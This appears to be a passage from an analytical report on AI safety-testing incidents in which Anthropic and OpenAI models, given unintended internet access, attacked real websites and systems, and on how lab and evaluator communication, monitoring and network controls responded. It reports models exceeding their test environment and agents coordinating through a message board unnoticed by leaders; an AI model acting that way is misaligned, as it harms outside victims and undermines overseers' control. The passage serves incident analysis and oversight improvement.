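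By 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The next day, AISI began an evaluation that included the same model. Neither organisation's public account mentions Anthropic warning AISI before AISI detected the problem itself. Anthropic had good reason to check its findings and contact the victims before publishing, but it could have sent a short private notice to everyone testing the model before finishing its analysis. Similarly, United's warning about the mountain failed to reach TWA because it stayed inside United.

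Irregular supplied testing to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its test environment had exposed both companies' models to the internet. An OpenAI model attacked a real website whose name matched that of its fictional target, much as Opus 4.7 had done. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who said the companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. If so, fixing the internet connection alone would leave part of the problem in place, and Anthropic's new written requirements for testing partners are a better response.

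OpenAI shared lessons less well internally. A team had seen the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI restarted the evaluations after its repair, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI's new rules specify when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve a restart. OpenAI could test these rules by giving different teams simulated warnings and measuring how long each warning takes to reach someone who can stop a run.

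By the end of August, all three organisations had announced tighter network controls and more monitoring of agents as they work. AISI and Anthropic had also introduced checks that tasks are solvable. The similarity suggests that they learned from one another, though they could have reached the same fixes independently. All three had just had their own incident, which gave them an unusually strong reason to change. Developers and testers that have not had one may be less likely to make the same changes, or to keep them once the incidents are no longer in the news.
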